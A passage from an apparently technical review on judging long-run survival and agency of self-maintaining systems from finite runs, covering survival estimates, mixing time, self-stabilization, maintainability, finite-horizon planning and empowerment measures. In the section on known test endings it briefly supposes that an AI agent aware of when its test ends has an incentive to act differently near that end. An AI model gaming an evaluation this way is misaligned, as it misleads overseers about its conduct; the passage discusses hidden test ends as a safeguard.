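This is close to the true value of about 10,100. If the hazard may change with age, the experimenter can divide the deaths at each age by the number of runs still under observation at that age, then subtract the result from one to get the chance of surviving that age. Multiplying these chances together gives an estimate of the survival curve, but only up to the age of the longest run. Both methods assume that runs were stopped for reasons unrelated to how close they were to failing. If the experimenter stopped runs because the animals looked ill, the estimated lifetime would be too long.

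In the neural cellular automata of Jain and colleagues, each successful configuration survived five runs of 1,000 generations. If the hazard is constant, those 5,000 generations give it an upper bound of 0.0006 per generation. At that bound, the chance of surviving 10,000 generations is about one in 400. Pooling all 20 successful configurations would give a much lower bound but leave out the four that died. Their early deaths suggest that the hazard in these systems is not constant.

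### What one run can show about mixing

An observer may also want to estimate long-run averages, such as the fraction of time a robot spends at its charger. A single run can provide such an estimate if it is long compared with the system's mixing time. This is the number of steps after which, whatever the starting state, the probability of finding the system in any given set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. Observations much closer together than the mixing time may contain largely the same information, so 1,000 steps of a system with a mixing time of 100 may be only about as informative as ten independent observations.

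The mixing time is usually unknown, and a run can be too short to reveal it. Suppose a robot normally works well but slips into a sluggish mode about once every 10,000 steps. In one version it recovers after about two steps. In another it takes about 10,000 steps to recover, so it is sluggish half the time. A run of 1,000 steps has a 90 percent chance of containing no slip, and the observer then cannot tell the versions apart, even though the mixing time is two or three steps in one and several thousand in the other.

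Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015) prove in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* that this difficulty affects every method of estimation. Their result concerns the relaxation time, which is closely related to the mixing time and measures how slowly a system forgets its starting state. Without further assumptions about the system, no method can reliably estimate the relaxation time to within a constant factor until the run has visited each state, on average, a number of times proportional to that time. An extended version, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017), shows that some systems with many states require even longer runs.

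Hsu and colleagues also give a method for calculating a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run, without knowing any of the transition probabilities. The interval narrows roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of steps n grows. If some states have hardly appeared, the interval may be too wide to be useful, but the observer can at least tell from its width that the run was too short.

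The guarantee depends on assumptions that self-maintaining systems often break. The system must have finitely many states and be able to reach each one from every other, which rules out permanent death. It must also be reversible, meaning that once it has settled, a recording of it would be statistically indistinguishable played forwards or backwards. Systems that live on a flow of energy usually aren't reversible, because they have cycles that run mainly in one direction, as when a robot charges its battery and then uses the charge for repairs.

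Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an experimenter who can restart the system in any chosen state can test its mixing time efficiently. In the example of the sluggish robot, a few short runs that start in the sluggish mode would show whether the robot recovers in two steps or in thousands. But the experimenter has to know that the sluggish mode exists, and a run of 1,000 steps would probably not have shown it.

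## Can the unbounded property be replaced by a bounded one?

Cells die and robots wear out, so nobody needs a system that runs for ever. "For ever" may just be shorthand for "long enough", and "eventually" for "soon enough". Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi observe in *From Liveness to Promptness* that engineers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some unknown k, and often find a system unacceptable if its waiting times have no limit.

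The unbounded property is a useful idealisation. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in Omega Regular Games*, point out that it is simple and doesn't depend on the size of a step. If a modeller divides every step into two smaller ones, "the robot eventually recovers" stays true, but "the robot recovers within six steps" may become false.

A claim such as "the robot always recovers eventually" sets no limit on how long a recovery may take or on how long the robot must keep recovering. Most of the formal replacements limit only the recovery time.

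### Returning from any state

In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Edsger Dijkstra (1974) considered networks of simple machines that can each see only their neighbours. The designer declares some states of the whole network legitimate, and every move from a legitimate state must lead to another legitimate state. The network is self-stabilizing if some machine can always move and the network reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever available move happens at each step. Dijkstra wrote that, as far as he knew, it had been an open question for over a year whether any non-trivial network could be self-stabilizing. He answered it by giving three designs that are.

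In the first design, the machines form a ring. Each holds a number from 0 to K − 1, where K is at least the number of machines, and can read its left neighbour's number. One special machine can move when its number equals its neighbour's, and it moves by adding one to its own number, going back to 0 after K − 1. Every other machine can move when its number differs from its neighbour's, and it moves by copying its neighbour's number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine can move.

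Consider a ring of three machines, each holding a number from 0 to 2, with the special machine's number written first. In normal operation the ring goes from 000 to 100, 110, 111, 211 and so on, as the right to move passes from machine to machine. Suppose a fault leaves the ring at 020, where all three machines can move. If the first machine moves, the ring is at 120, and the second and third can still move. If the second then copies the first, the ring is at 110, where only the third can move, and normal operation has resumed. Checking all 27 states shows that no recovery in this ring takes more than two moves.

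Dijkstra's definition doesn't limit the number of moves a recovery can take, but a network with finitely many states always has such a limit. A recovery with more moves than there are illegitimate states would visit one of those states twice. The same moves could then repeat forever, and the network would not be self-stabilizing.

The condition "whatever state it starts in" is harder to satisfy. A dead cell does not come back to life, so if death is one of the possible states, a mortal system cannot be self-stabilizing in the full sense. The definition also treats a fault as a new starting state and assumes nothing else goes wrong during recovery.

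### Recovering when left alone

Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, proposed a definition that allows for both problems. Baral, Eiter and colleagues, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, illustrate the motive with the example of a customer service inbox. If messages arrive fast enough, even a diligent agent never empties it, so "the inbox is empty infinitely often" is false for that agent, just as it is for one that never opens a message.

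The definition starts from a policy, which fixes the agent's action in each state, and a list of the outside events that can happen there. Together, these determine every state the system can reach from its permitted starting states. The policy k-maintains a set of desired states if, from each reachable state, the system reaches a desired state within k steps whenever no outside event interferes during those steps. If an event interferes, it leads to another reachable state, and k steps without interference are enough from there too. Baral and colleagues note that self-stabilization is essentially the case in which every state is a permitted start and k can be any finite number.

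Their main example has two buffers with room for three objects each. Outside events add objects to the first buffer, and the agent's goal is to keep that buffer empty. It can move an object to the second buffer or process one that is already there, which removes it. (The objects could be a robot's worn parts, and the second buffer its workbench.) One policy is to move an object whenever the second buffer has room and otherwise to process one. If both buffers are full, the contents change like this:

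(3, 3) → (3, 2) → (2, 3) → (2, 2) → (1, 3) → (1, 2) → (0, 3)

No other state takes longer, so the policy 6-maintains an empty first buffer. If a new object arrives when the buffers are at (1, 2), one step before recovery, they move to (2, 2), and recovery then takes three more quiet steps. If an object arrives every time the system reaches (1, 2), the first buffer never empties. The policy still 6-maintains an empty first buffer, because the system never gets six quiet steps in a row.

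A finite observation can refute this claim, since six quiet steps in a row without an empty first buffer would contradict it. But the record has to show which changes came from outside, and a record without six consecutive quiet steps may not test the claim.

The definition also depends on what counts as outside interference. Nakamura and colleagues offered a proof that if a policy makes the system keep returning to the desired states whatever outside events occur, it also does so when left alone. Baral and colleagues correct this by pointing out that the system may need an outside event to recover. For example, suppose a model contains a wilted plant that can do nothing for itself, and the only possible next event is rain. The plant always recovers, but no number of undisturbed steps would revive it. Since self-maintaining systems live on matter and energy from their surroundings, a modeller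 has to decide which outside events are disturbances and which are part of the normal supply.

### Finding a policy

Nakamura and colleagues construct policies by taking, in every state, the first step of a shortest route to a desired state. Baral and Eiter (2004), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*, note that this method produces only correct policies but can miss some that exist. One of their examples can be retold as a story about a robot that can reach its charger in two steps along a ledge or three along a corridor. On the ledge, a gust of wind may blow it into a pit with no way out. The shortest-route method chooses the ledge, finds no route out of the pit and reports failure, although the corridor is safe.

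Baral and Eiter's algorithm works by elimination, much like the one for the viability kernel. With k = 3, it first rules out the pit, then the ledge, because an outside event can lead from there to the pit. The corridor remains and takes only three steps, so the algorithm returns that route. With k = 2, it would also rule out the start and report that no policy exists.

For each state, the algorithm keeps a counter of the largest number of quiet steps it has shown to be too few. If the counter reaches k, the algorithm rules out that state and every state from which an outside event can lead to it. The counters never go down and never exceed k, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. Baral and colleagues add that the running time is linear if k is a small constant.

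These results assume an explicit list of the model's states. If the states are described by variables instead, the list can be exponentially longer than the description. Baral and Eiter prove that the problem is then EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

### Bounds that nobody knows

In temporal logic, "within k steps" is short for "now, or at the next step, or at the one after", and so on up to k. Adding this bound can turn a liveness claim into one that a finite observation can refute. "The cell eventually divides" could still be true however long the cell has gone without dividing, but observing 100 steps is enough to settle "the cell divides within 100 steps".

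A finite record can refute the bounded property only if the bound k is known. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger discuss two programs that take turns on one processor. Ordinary fairness requires that neither program waits forever. If neither may take more than a known number k of turns in a row, then k + 1 turns in a row by one program are a violation. Finitary fairness requires only that some limit exists. It excludes a schedule in which one program waits for one turn, then two, then three, and so on without end. But no finite record can refute finitary fairness, because every such record is compatible with some limit, as with repair times.

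Assuming a limit can still change what is provable, even if the limit is unknown. Under ordinary fairness, programs on separate computers cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger show that under finitary fairness they can, however many fail. But they also prove that for programs with finitely many states, replacing ordinary fairness with finitary fairness does not change which temporal-logic claims hold.

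Another complication is that each run may have a limit even though no single limit holds for all runs. Kupferman and colleagues give an example with only three states. It can be described as a robot that works normally for any length of time, may then break down for one step, and afterwards works forever. Every run is eventually always stable. But for every k, some run breaks down after step k, so no k makes "stable from step k onward" true of all runs.

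Kupferman and colleagues call an "eventually" requirement prompt if a single time limit holds for every run. They show how to check a finite model for this without guessing the limit, and the problem is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL formulas. If a limit exists, it may be linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. An engineer can therefore use a model to calculate how long to wait, but an observer who has only a record of the system's behavior still has to choose a limit.

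### What happens at the limit

The choice of a limit needs a justification. Kupferman and colleagues note that in many applications the limit depends on a system that nobody has built yet, or changes when the system changes. With a limit of 100 steps, a robot fails if a single repair takes 101 steps, even if the delay did no harm.

A limit on recovery time also sets no limit on the robot's lifetime. The robot with 10,000 spare parts repairs itself within a day, every day, until the parts run out. A finite test can prove the claim only if we limit the lifetime as well, for example to 10,000 days. The robot then passes and the claim is true, but the claim doesn't cover the breakdown that follows.

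A known end can even cause such a breakdown if the system chooses its actions with that end in mind. In *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon*, Chatterjee and Doyen describe a traveller who gains or loses points on each road and wants the highest total after T steps. One route is a circuit whose first step takes away a point and whose last step returns it. The traveller can also leave the circuit at its starting point, which gains a point but leads to a place where every later step loses one. If T is one more than a whole number of circuits, the best plan is to go round until one step remains and then take the exit. The traveller finishes with one point but would lose a point at every step after that, forever. Similarly, a robot judged by its battery charge at a known hour might do best to skip its repairs just before then, and an AI agent that knows when its test ends can have a similar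 incentive.

Chatterjee and Doyen mention the Prisoner's Dilemma as another case. Each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players know which round is the last, betrayal in that round has no later consequences. Both can foresee that betrayal, so cooperating in the round before brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. If the players know only the expected number of rounds, cooperation can be worthwhile.

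### Taking the limit from the use or the surroundings

One way to justify a limit is to base it on the intended use. If the owners will replace a robot after ten years, they need a claim that covers ten years. Someone who buys it second-hand needs a different claim, and the old test may be little help.

Nakamura and colleagues relate the limit to the rate of disturbances. If each step takes at most t seconds, a k-maintaining policy needs at most k · t undisturbed seconds to recover, so an operator can restrict outside events to one every k · t seconds. Or the operator can start from the rate of events the system must accept, calculate the largest k that rate allows, and look for a k-maintaining policy.

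In the buffer example, six quiet steps between arrivals are always enough, but more than necessary. If both buffers are full and an object then arrives on every fourth step, the first buffer still empties after 15 steps. With an arrival on every third step, it may never empty. Nakamura and colleagues also define a version that permits up to l outside events during the k steps. The buffer policy meets it with k = 9 if at most one object arrives, and with k = 12 if at most two do.

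All this holds only if disturbances are as rare as the operator assumes. A database can delay new updates until it has repaired the effects of the last one, but a cell cannot control when a heatwave comes. A low average rate is not enough, because disturbances may come in clusters.

### Ending in a safe state

In model predictive control, a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Control engineers often restrict the state in which each plan may end. Consider the animal that stores up to 4 units of energy, uses one when it idles and can refill the store only at level 3 or 4. Suppose feeding always works, and the animal plans two steps ahead, feeding as rarely as it can without dying within the plan. At level 4 it plans to idle twice, so it idles once and reaches 3. Idling twice more would leave it alive at level 1, so it idles again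 and reaches 2, where it can no longer feed and will die.

If every plan must end at level 4, the animal lives for ever. From level 4, the plan with the least feeding is to idle and then feed. From level 3, the only possible plan is to feed twice, so the animal alternates between idling and feeding. Feeding at level 4 leaves the animal at level 4, so after each step it can take the rest of its old plan and add one more feeding. It therefore always has an acceptable plan. In Chatterjee and Doyen's example, requiring the traveller to end on the circuit would likewise rule out the exit.

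The short plan is safe only because the animal can stay at level 4 for ever, and checking a single step is enough to prove this. A proof for all time can therefore be shorter than a step-by-step check of the next 10,000 steps, which is a reason to keep unbounded claims even if nobody needs a system to last for ever.

The method requires a set of states already proven safe, and it can reject a good state if the plan is too short to reach that set from there.

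### Hiding the end

A tester can also make the end of the test unpredictable. Suppose a test stops after each step with probability 1/100, and so lasts 100 steps on average. For Chatterjee and Doyen's traveller, taking the exit then gains one point but leads to an average of 99 later losses, so staying on the circuit is better. Planning for such a test is mathematically the same as discounting, in which each step counts slightly less than the one before.

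Random stopping gives less protection against slow harm. Only about one such test in 23,000 runs for more than 1,000 steps, so an agent living off a store that lasts 1,000 steps has almost no reason to replenish it.

Chatterjee and Doyen also consider an adversary who knows the plan and can choose any probability distribution over stopping times with mean T. If the plan ever includes the exit, the adversary can make nearly all tests stop after one step and a very few stop extremely late. The average loss can then come close to T points, however late the traveller leaves the circuit. A traveller who stays on the circuit for ever is never more than one point down. The traveller therefore has to plan for an unlimited future, even though the expected test length is finite. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that in every such problem some plan that always makes the same choice at the same place is optimal,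 and that one can be found in polynomial time.

An agent that doesn't know when the test will end has different reasons for acting, but the observer still gets only a finite record, which cannot rule out a later failure.

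## How is agency measured over a finite horizon?

A single run cannot show agency, so every measure of it compares several possible runs. Empowerment compares the outcomes of different actions. Semantic information compares a system with a copy that has lost its information about its surroundings, and policy sensitivity compares slightly different policies.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure "how much control or influence" an agent has (quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, 2025). Calculating it requires a starting state, a horizon of H steps and an outcome to observe after the last step. A model of the system gives the probability of each outcome for every sequence of H actions.

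Suppose the system picks its sequence A at random, and Y is the outcome. The mutual information between them is the average amount, in bits, by which learning A reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(A; Y) = U(Y) − U(Y | A)

Here U is the entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; Y) over all ways of choosing the action sequence. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to outcome. Empowerment therefore measures what the system could do, regardless of what it usually does.

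Suppose a robot can press a switch or leave it alone, and the outcome is the state of a lamp one step later. The robot's empowerment is 1 bit if the switch is wired to the lamp and 0 if it is not. If the contact is loose and a press works only half the time, a robot that presses with probability p turns the lamp on with probability p/2. The mutual information between its action and the lamp's state is then h(p/2) − p, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The empowerment is the maximum of this quantity, which occurs at p = 0.4 and is 0.722 − 0.4, or about 0.32 bits.

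Empowerment is much easier to calculate when chance plays no part. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a proof that it is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the system can reach. Knowing the action sequence leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals U(Y). U(Y) is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which the system can achieve by choosing one sequence for each outcome and picking among these at random. On a long track, a robot that can step left, step right or stay can reach three positions in one step and five in two, so its empowerment is 1.58 and 2.32 bits. There are nine two-action sequences, but several end in the same place. Against a wall at the end of the track, the robot's empowerment is only 1 bit for one step and 1.58 bits for two.

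Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, add that the agent must be able to sense its influence, so the outcome measured is often a reading of the agent's own sensors. Some researchers also use empowerment to produce behaviour. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the idea that organisms act to maintain or increase their empowerment, and mentions experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high.

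### When the horizon decides the result

Tsiokos gives a clear example of how much the horizon can matter, in a single-author preprint about a toy model. The agent is the one that moves around a ring and pays for repairs from a budget. Tsiokos compares two versions with the same noise, costs and budgets. In one, the effect of a move left or right depends on a phase that changes from step to step, so the order of moves matters. In the other, the phase has no influence on the moves. The outcome is the agent's position on the ring, and the scores are medians, in bits, over the states in the viability kernel:

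| Horizon in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves depend on the phase | 1.049 | 1.661 | 1.633 | 1.689 | 1.663 |
| Moves do not depend on the phase | 1.049 | 1.122 | 1.103 | 1.086 | 1.072 |

The two versions score the same on a one-step test, because a single action has no order. On a two-step test, the first version scores 48 percent higher. To show where the difference comes from, Tsiokos compares "right, then left" with "left, then right" from one starting state. The resulting distributions of positions differ by 0.672 in the first version and 0.096 in the second, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Tsiokos describes the second pair as coinciding, which is not quite accurate, but the contrast between the versions is still large.

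A longer horizon does not always raise the score. In the second version, the score falls once the horizon exceeds two steps. Noise probably contributes, since the agent commits to a whole sequence in advance and can't correct for a slip. The budget may contribute too. Tsiokos counts only sequences that the starting budget can fully cover, and acknowledges that this can misjudge agents whose budget refills during the run.

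A longer horizon can also turn a score of zero into a positive one. Suppose a robot stands at a locked door with a keypad, presses one of ten digits each minute, and needs a four-digit code. The outcome is whether the door is open. For horizons of one, two and three minutes, the empowerment is 0 bits because no sequence that short opens the door. At four minutes it is 1 bit. A researcher who stopped at three minutes would conclude that the robot has no influence on the door, and would get the same zeros if the keypad did nothing.

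The full bit at four minutes also does not reflect how hard the code is to find. Only one sequence in 10,000 opens the door, so a researcher who tried 1,000 random sequences would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing it open.

Influence can also fade. Suppose another robot has one minute of charge left and can choose whether to run a heater for that minute. A minute later, the room is warm or cold depending on that choice, so the robot's influence is 1 bit. A day later, the room is at its usual temperature either way, so the influence is 0 bits. The robot with the heater therefore has influence over a one-minute horizon but not a one-day horizon, while the reverse is true of the robot at the door.

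The door example requires a long horizon only because the chosen outcome leaves out the digits already entered. If the outcome is the complete state, including the keypad's memory, the robot scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, after a single press. In a model, checking single steps can therefore rule out influence at every horizon, just as it can show that a set is invariant. If, in every state, all actions give the same probabilities for the next complete state, then no sequence of actions makes a difference at any horizon.

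### Very long horizons

In a deterministic model with finitely many states, if a system can always stand still, any state it can reach within one horizon it can also reach within a longer one. The set of reachable states therefore grows with the horizon until one more step adds no new states, and after that it never grows again. Calculating empowerment up to that point gives its value for every longer horizon.

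This limit discards a lot of detail. In a maze of 100 squares where every square eventually leads to every other, the long-horizon score is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, at every square, including junctions and dead ends. But the limit still reveals traps. If the maze also has a pit of four squares with no way out, a robot in the pit scores at most 2 bits at any horizon. Short horizons are therefore better for comparing positions, while long horizons are better for checking whether a system can permanently lose its influence.

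When chance affects the outcome, a researcher usually has to consider the action sequences themselves, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon. With three possible actions at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps. A researcher can also look for a natural horizon in the system. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) discusses a controller that can bring about more states from an upright pendulum than from a hanging one. It also reports that a characteristic horizon may emerge from the dynamics alone. This would avoid an arbitrary choice of horizon, but only for a researcher who knows the dynamics.

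*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version of the measure, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far, and counts influence on the whole run instead of on its last state. This score is never lower than the original one and can be much higher. If only one of two levers works, at random, and the robot must pull one without knowing which works, its choice doesn't affect the chance that the lamp comes on, so the score is 0 bits. If the robot can first look at a light that shows which lever works, it can control whether the lamp comes on, so the score is 1 bit.

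Counting the whole run also removes the limit set by the number of possible final states. A robot wired to a lamp can have at most 1 bit of influence on the lamp's final state, but over ten steps it can produce any of 1,024 on-off patterns, which is 10 bits. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count the same thing.

*Goal Revelation* also notes that, in practice, a capacity describes what can be achieved over repeated uses, in the limit. For the switch with the loose contact, a capacity of 0.32 bits means that someone could use the lamp to send messages at a rate approaching 32 bits per 100 trials, with a chance of error that shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows. So even a measure with a one-step horizon refers to an unlimited series of trials, each starting afresh.

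### False agency

An agency score is only as reliable as the model used to compute it, and Tsiokos includes two checks for falsely detected agency. The first tests whether the measure counts activity as influence, using a system that moves and changes but has only one available action. This system scores 0 bits at horizons of one, two and three steps because only one action sequence is possible, so knowing the sequence provides no information.

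In the second check, an outside schedule sets the next state of the surroundings, and the agent's actions have no effect. A correct model gives 0 bits, but a model that lists the schedule as the agent's action gives 1 bit. An observer who mistook the workshop timer for part of the robot would make the same error about the lamp. The error can't be detected from the calculation, because each result is correct for its model. To detect it, the observer has to check whether the agent can set the supposed action independently of the schedule.

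Researchers who estimate mutual information from trials, without a model, need a third check. Suppose a robot has no influence on an outcome with ten equally likely values, and a researcher tries 1,000 action sequences ten times each. By chance, some outcomes will occur more often after some sequences than after others. Mutual information calculated directly from these frequencies, with all sequences weighted equally, will average about 0.77 bits, although the true value is zero. The researcher can detect this error by shuffling the outcomes among the trials and repeating the calculation. If the shuffled data also give about 0.77 bits, the original score is no evidence of influence. Testing more sequences, with the same number of trials for each, does not remove the error. Long horizons are especially prone to it because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

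### Influence without a goal

A system can have a lot of influence without pursuing anything. A robot that can enter any of eight empty cupboards has 3 bits of influence. A robot choosing between two doors, one of which leads to a charger, has only 1 bit, but its choice may determine whether it survives.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which discusses how people might lose control to an adviser, objects that empowerment has no connection to any reward, so a drop in it doesn't show how much people can still attain by their own standards. Measures that include goals have other problems. One such measure, POWER, averages the best attainable reward over many possible goals. *Individual Disempowerment* objects that the result depends on how likely each goal is assumed to be, and that someone who receives high rewards whatever they do would score highly without having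 any influence over what happens.

Defenders of empowerment can reply that it was never meant to measure goals. Tsiokos calls it a proxy for making a difference, and points out that an agent with high empowerment may be aimless, while a strongly goal-directed system may act through a narrow channel. Judging goals by behaviour alone is also too permissive, because it would count a thermostat, which returns a room to a temperature that a person chose. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that if an observer ascribes agency wherever there seems to be a preferred state, the concept no longer separates norms a system generates from functions someone else assigns to it. The defence of empowerment works if influence is treated as one part of agency, but it doesn't make empowerment a test for the stronger kinds of agency.

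Another response is to add a goal to the measure. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) mentions versions that trade empowerment off against a reward or maximise it subject to a constraint on reward. For a self-maintaining system, an obvious candidate for the goal is to go on existing.

### Information that keeps a system alive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert base their measure on that goal. It tracks influence from the environment to the system, the opposite direction from empowerment, and measures how much of the system's information about its environment helps it persist. By their scrambling comparison, very little of this information helps rocks and hurricanes persist, but a lot of it helps birds that have hidden food.

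Quantifying agency requires a measure V of how well the system is maintaining itself. One choice is the negative entropy of the system's state, which is high when the system is likely to be in one of a few states. Only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium would be a living *E. coli*, so a bacterium whose state is very uncertain is almost certainly dead. But a dead system can also have low entropy. Low entropy is also weak evidence of a system's identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have it. If the viability region is known, the probability of being inside it is a more direct choice for V.

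The value of a system's information is then the difference after a time τ:

ΔV = V(with the information) − V(with the information scrambled)

This can be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better without the information.

Scrambling all the information shows whether it matters, but not how much of it matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble part of it, and define the amount of semantic information as the smallest amount that must be kept to leave V unchanged. In their example, a simulated agent is in the middle of a row of five places, one of which holds food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But it can eat from its own place or either adjacent one, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle three places, which takes 1.37 bits. With τ set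 at five steps, the other 0.95 bits do not affect V.

They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of such information. If so, the choice of τ can decide whether it counts as one. As a made-up example, suppose that birds that remember their food stores die at a constant rate of 0.5 per year, and birds with scrambled memories at a rate of 2 per year. Let V be the probability of being alive. The value of memory after t years is then

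e^(−0.5t) − e^(−2t)

The difference in survival probability between the two groups is 0.004 after one day, because nearly all the birds in both groups are alive, and 0.007 after ten years, because nearly all are dead. It peaks at 0.47 after about 11 months.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend times over which information has some effect on survival. For humans, they put these between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years. They also suggest choosing the τ that maximises the measure, which for these birds would be 11 months. That choice is the most likely to reveal any effect of a system's information, but it may mean comparing two systems over very different times.

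### Foragers with noisy sensors

Using expected lifetime as V avoids choosing τ. The birds' expected lifetime is 2 years with memory and half a year without it, so memory adds a year and a half. This gain equals the difference in survival probability added up over all times.

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) took this approach with a simulated forager. The forager moves across a square at constant speed, burning fuel, while items of food appear and decay around it. It turns towards food it senses within a distance R, and collects any food within a smaller distance r. It dies when its fuel runs out. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled its information by adding a random error to the direction it turns. If the error is spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle, the sensor supplies log₂(1/η) bits each time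 it detects food.

They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. Small errors hardly changed the average lifetime, but beyond a certain noise level it fell steeply. The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that sets off from distance R with an error of angle θ passes the food at a distance of R · sin θ, so it never misses if that distance is at most r. If R is twice r, errors of up to 30 degrees on either side are harmless. This 60-degree range is one sixth of the circle, so the forager needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits per detection. More precise information only shortens its path slightly.

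The threshold depends on the ratio of r to R, not on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. It also stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues used the median or other points of the lifetime distribution instead of the average, and when the foragers searched in random walks or in steps of widely varying speed.

But expected lifetime is useful only if lifetimes are finite, and preferably short enough to simulate. A faster forager sweeps more ground for the same fuel. According to Sowinski and colleagues' formula, a forager with a useless sensor lives on average for

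(initial fuel / rate of burning) / (1 − v/v*)

where v is its speed and v* a critical speed. At half the critical speed, it lives twice as long as its initial fuel would last, and at 90 percent of it, ten times as long. As v approaches v*, the expected lifetime grows without limit, and no finite set of runs could measure it. A researcher who cut the runs short would have brought back a horizon.

### Sensitivity to the policy

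Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, propose a measure that combines action with survival. Let V be the system's distance from death, and let its policy π give the probability of each action in each situation. The expected total of V up to a horizon T is

J(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ V dt]

One definition of agency is |∂J/∂π|, the size of the change in J, a measure of the system's survival, for a small change in its policy π. The score is low if the system's choices hardly affect its survival and high if survival depends on acting appropriately. The definition doesn't specify the time horizon T.

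As an example, the animal with an energy store of 4 units feeds only at level 3 or 4, and feeding always works. It starts at level 4 and feeds with probability q whenever it can. V is its energy level, and the integral becomes a sum over steps. For T = 1, J is 3 + q, so the sensitivity to q is 1 for every q. For T = 2, J is 5 + 4q − q², so the sensitivity is 4 − 2q, which falls from 4 for an animal that never feeds to 2 for one that always does.

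With T = 100, the order reverses. The animal that always feeds scores 100, because missing a feeding at any of the 100 steps would leave it one unit lower for one step. The animal that never feeds scores only 11. It can feed at level 4, where one feeding would add 4 units to the total over the rest of its life, and at level 3, where one feeding would add 7. After that it is too weak to feed and soon dies. The two animals have the same body in the same world, so their empowerment at level 4 is identical, but their policy sensitivity depends on their habits as well as their abilities.

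The sensitivity also depends on how the modeller describes a change of policy. If the policy is a single number, such as the angle at which a lizard lies to the sun, and the lizard has already found the best angle, a slight change has almost no effect and the sensitivity is zero, even if other angles would kill it. If the policy is instead a set of probabilities of actions, as in Solé and colleagues' definition, moving some probability to a deadly angle lowers J.

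Solé and colleagues place most artificial systems low on agency, partly because people can copy, pause or restart them, so their existence doesn't depend on what they do. By this measure, a chess program that wins every game would score zero if no move affects whether it keeps running, even though it would have high empowerment over the board. Which result is right depends on whether agency means influence in general or influence on one's own survival.

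### Where the system ends and which outcome counts

Each of these measures requires a decision about what belongs to the system. For example, a remote-controlled robot might have an operator who can press one of two buttons. If the system is the robot alone, its empowerment is 0 bits, because the commands come from outside and the robot has only one response to each. If the system includes the operator, its empowerment is 1 bit. Tsiokos's test with the schedule depends on the same decision. The 1 bit in that test is false because the schedule lies outside the agent. If the clock that drives the schedule were part of the agent, the same calculation would describe the agent's own influence.

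*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that the paper calls arbitrary. One commitment is where to draw the system's boundary, and nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Another is the choice of causal variables, which can determine whether an action appears to start inside or outside the system.

Measured influence also depends on the resolution chosen for the outcome. A robot that can stop at any of 100 points a centimetre apart has 6.64 bits of influence if the outcome is its exact position, but 1 bit if the outcome is only which half of the track it is on. Similarly, the influence of the robot with the heater would last longer if its thermometer were more precise. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats empowerment as a property of the connection between an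 agent and its environment, for a stated horizon and resolution.

A score that depends on a frame can still be meaningful. A train's speed also depends on the frame, and two people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. But some frames are easier to defend than others, so calling the choice "arbitrary" may be too strong. For a self-maintaining system, there is a reason to draw the boundary around the parts it maintains through its own activity, which would include the robot's repair arm and exclude its operator.

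Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the frame (the boundary, the time τ and the starting conditions) that gives the most semantic information. In a known model, such a search might find agents that nobody had thought to look for. In a noisy record, a search over many frames will also find some high scores by chance, so a researcher who chooses a frame this way should recalculate its score on runs not used in the search.

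## How are finite measures of long-run stability chosen and checked?

Suppose engineers want to know whether a robot will last 10,000 days but can test it for only 100. They need a proxy measure, something they can measure within 100 days that varies with how long the robot will last. Battery wear might work. The link between the proxy and the lifetime must also hold when the robot or its surroundings change. For example, installing a different kind of battery later may change how wear relates to lifetime.

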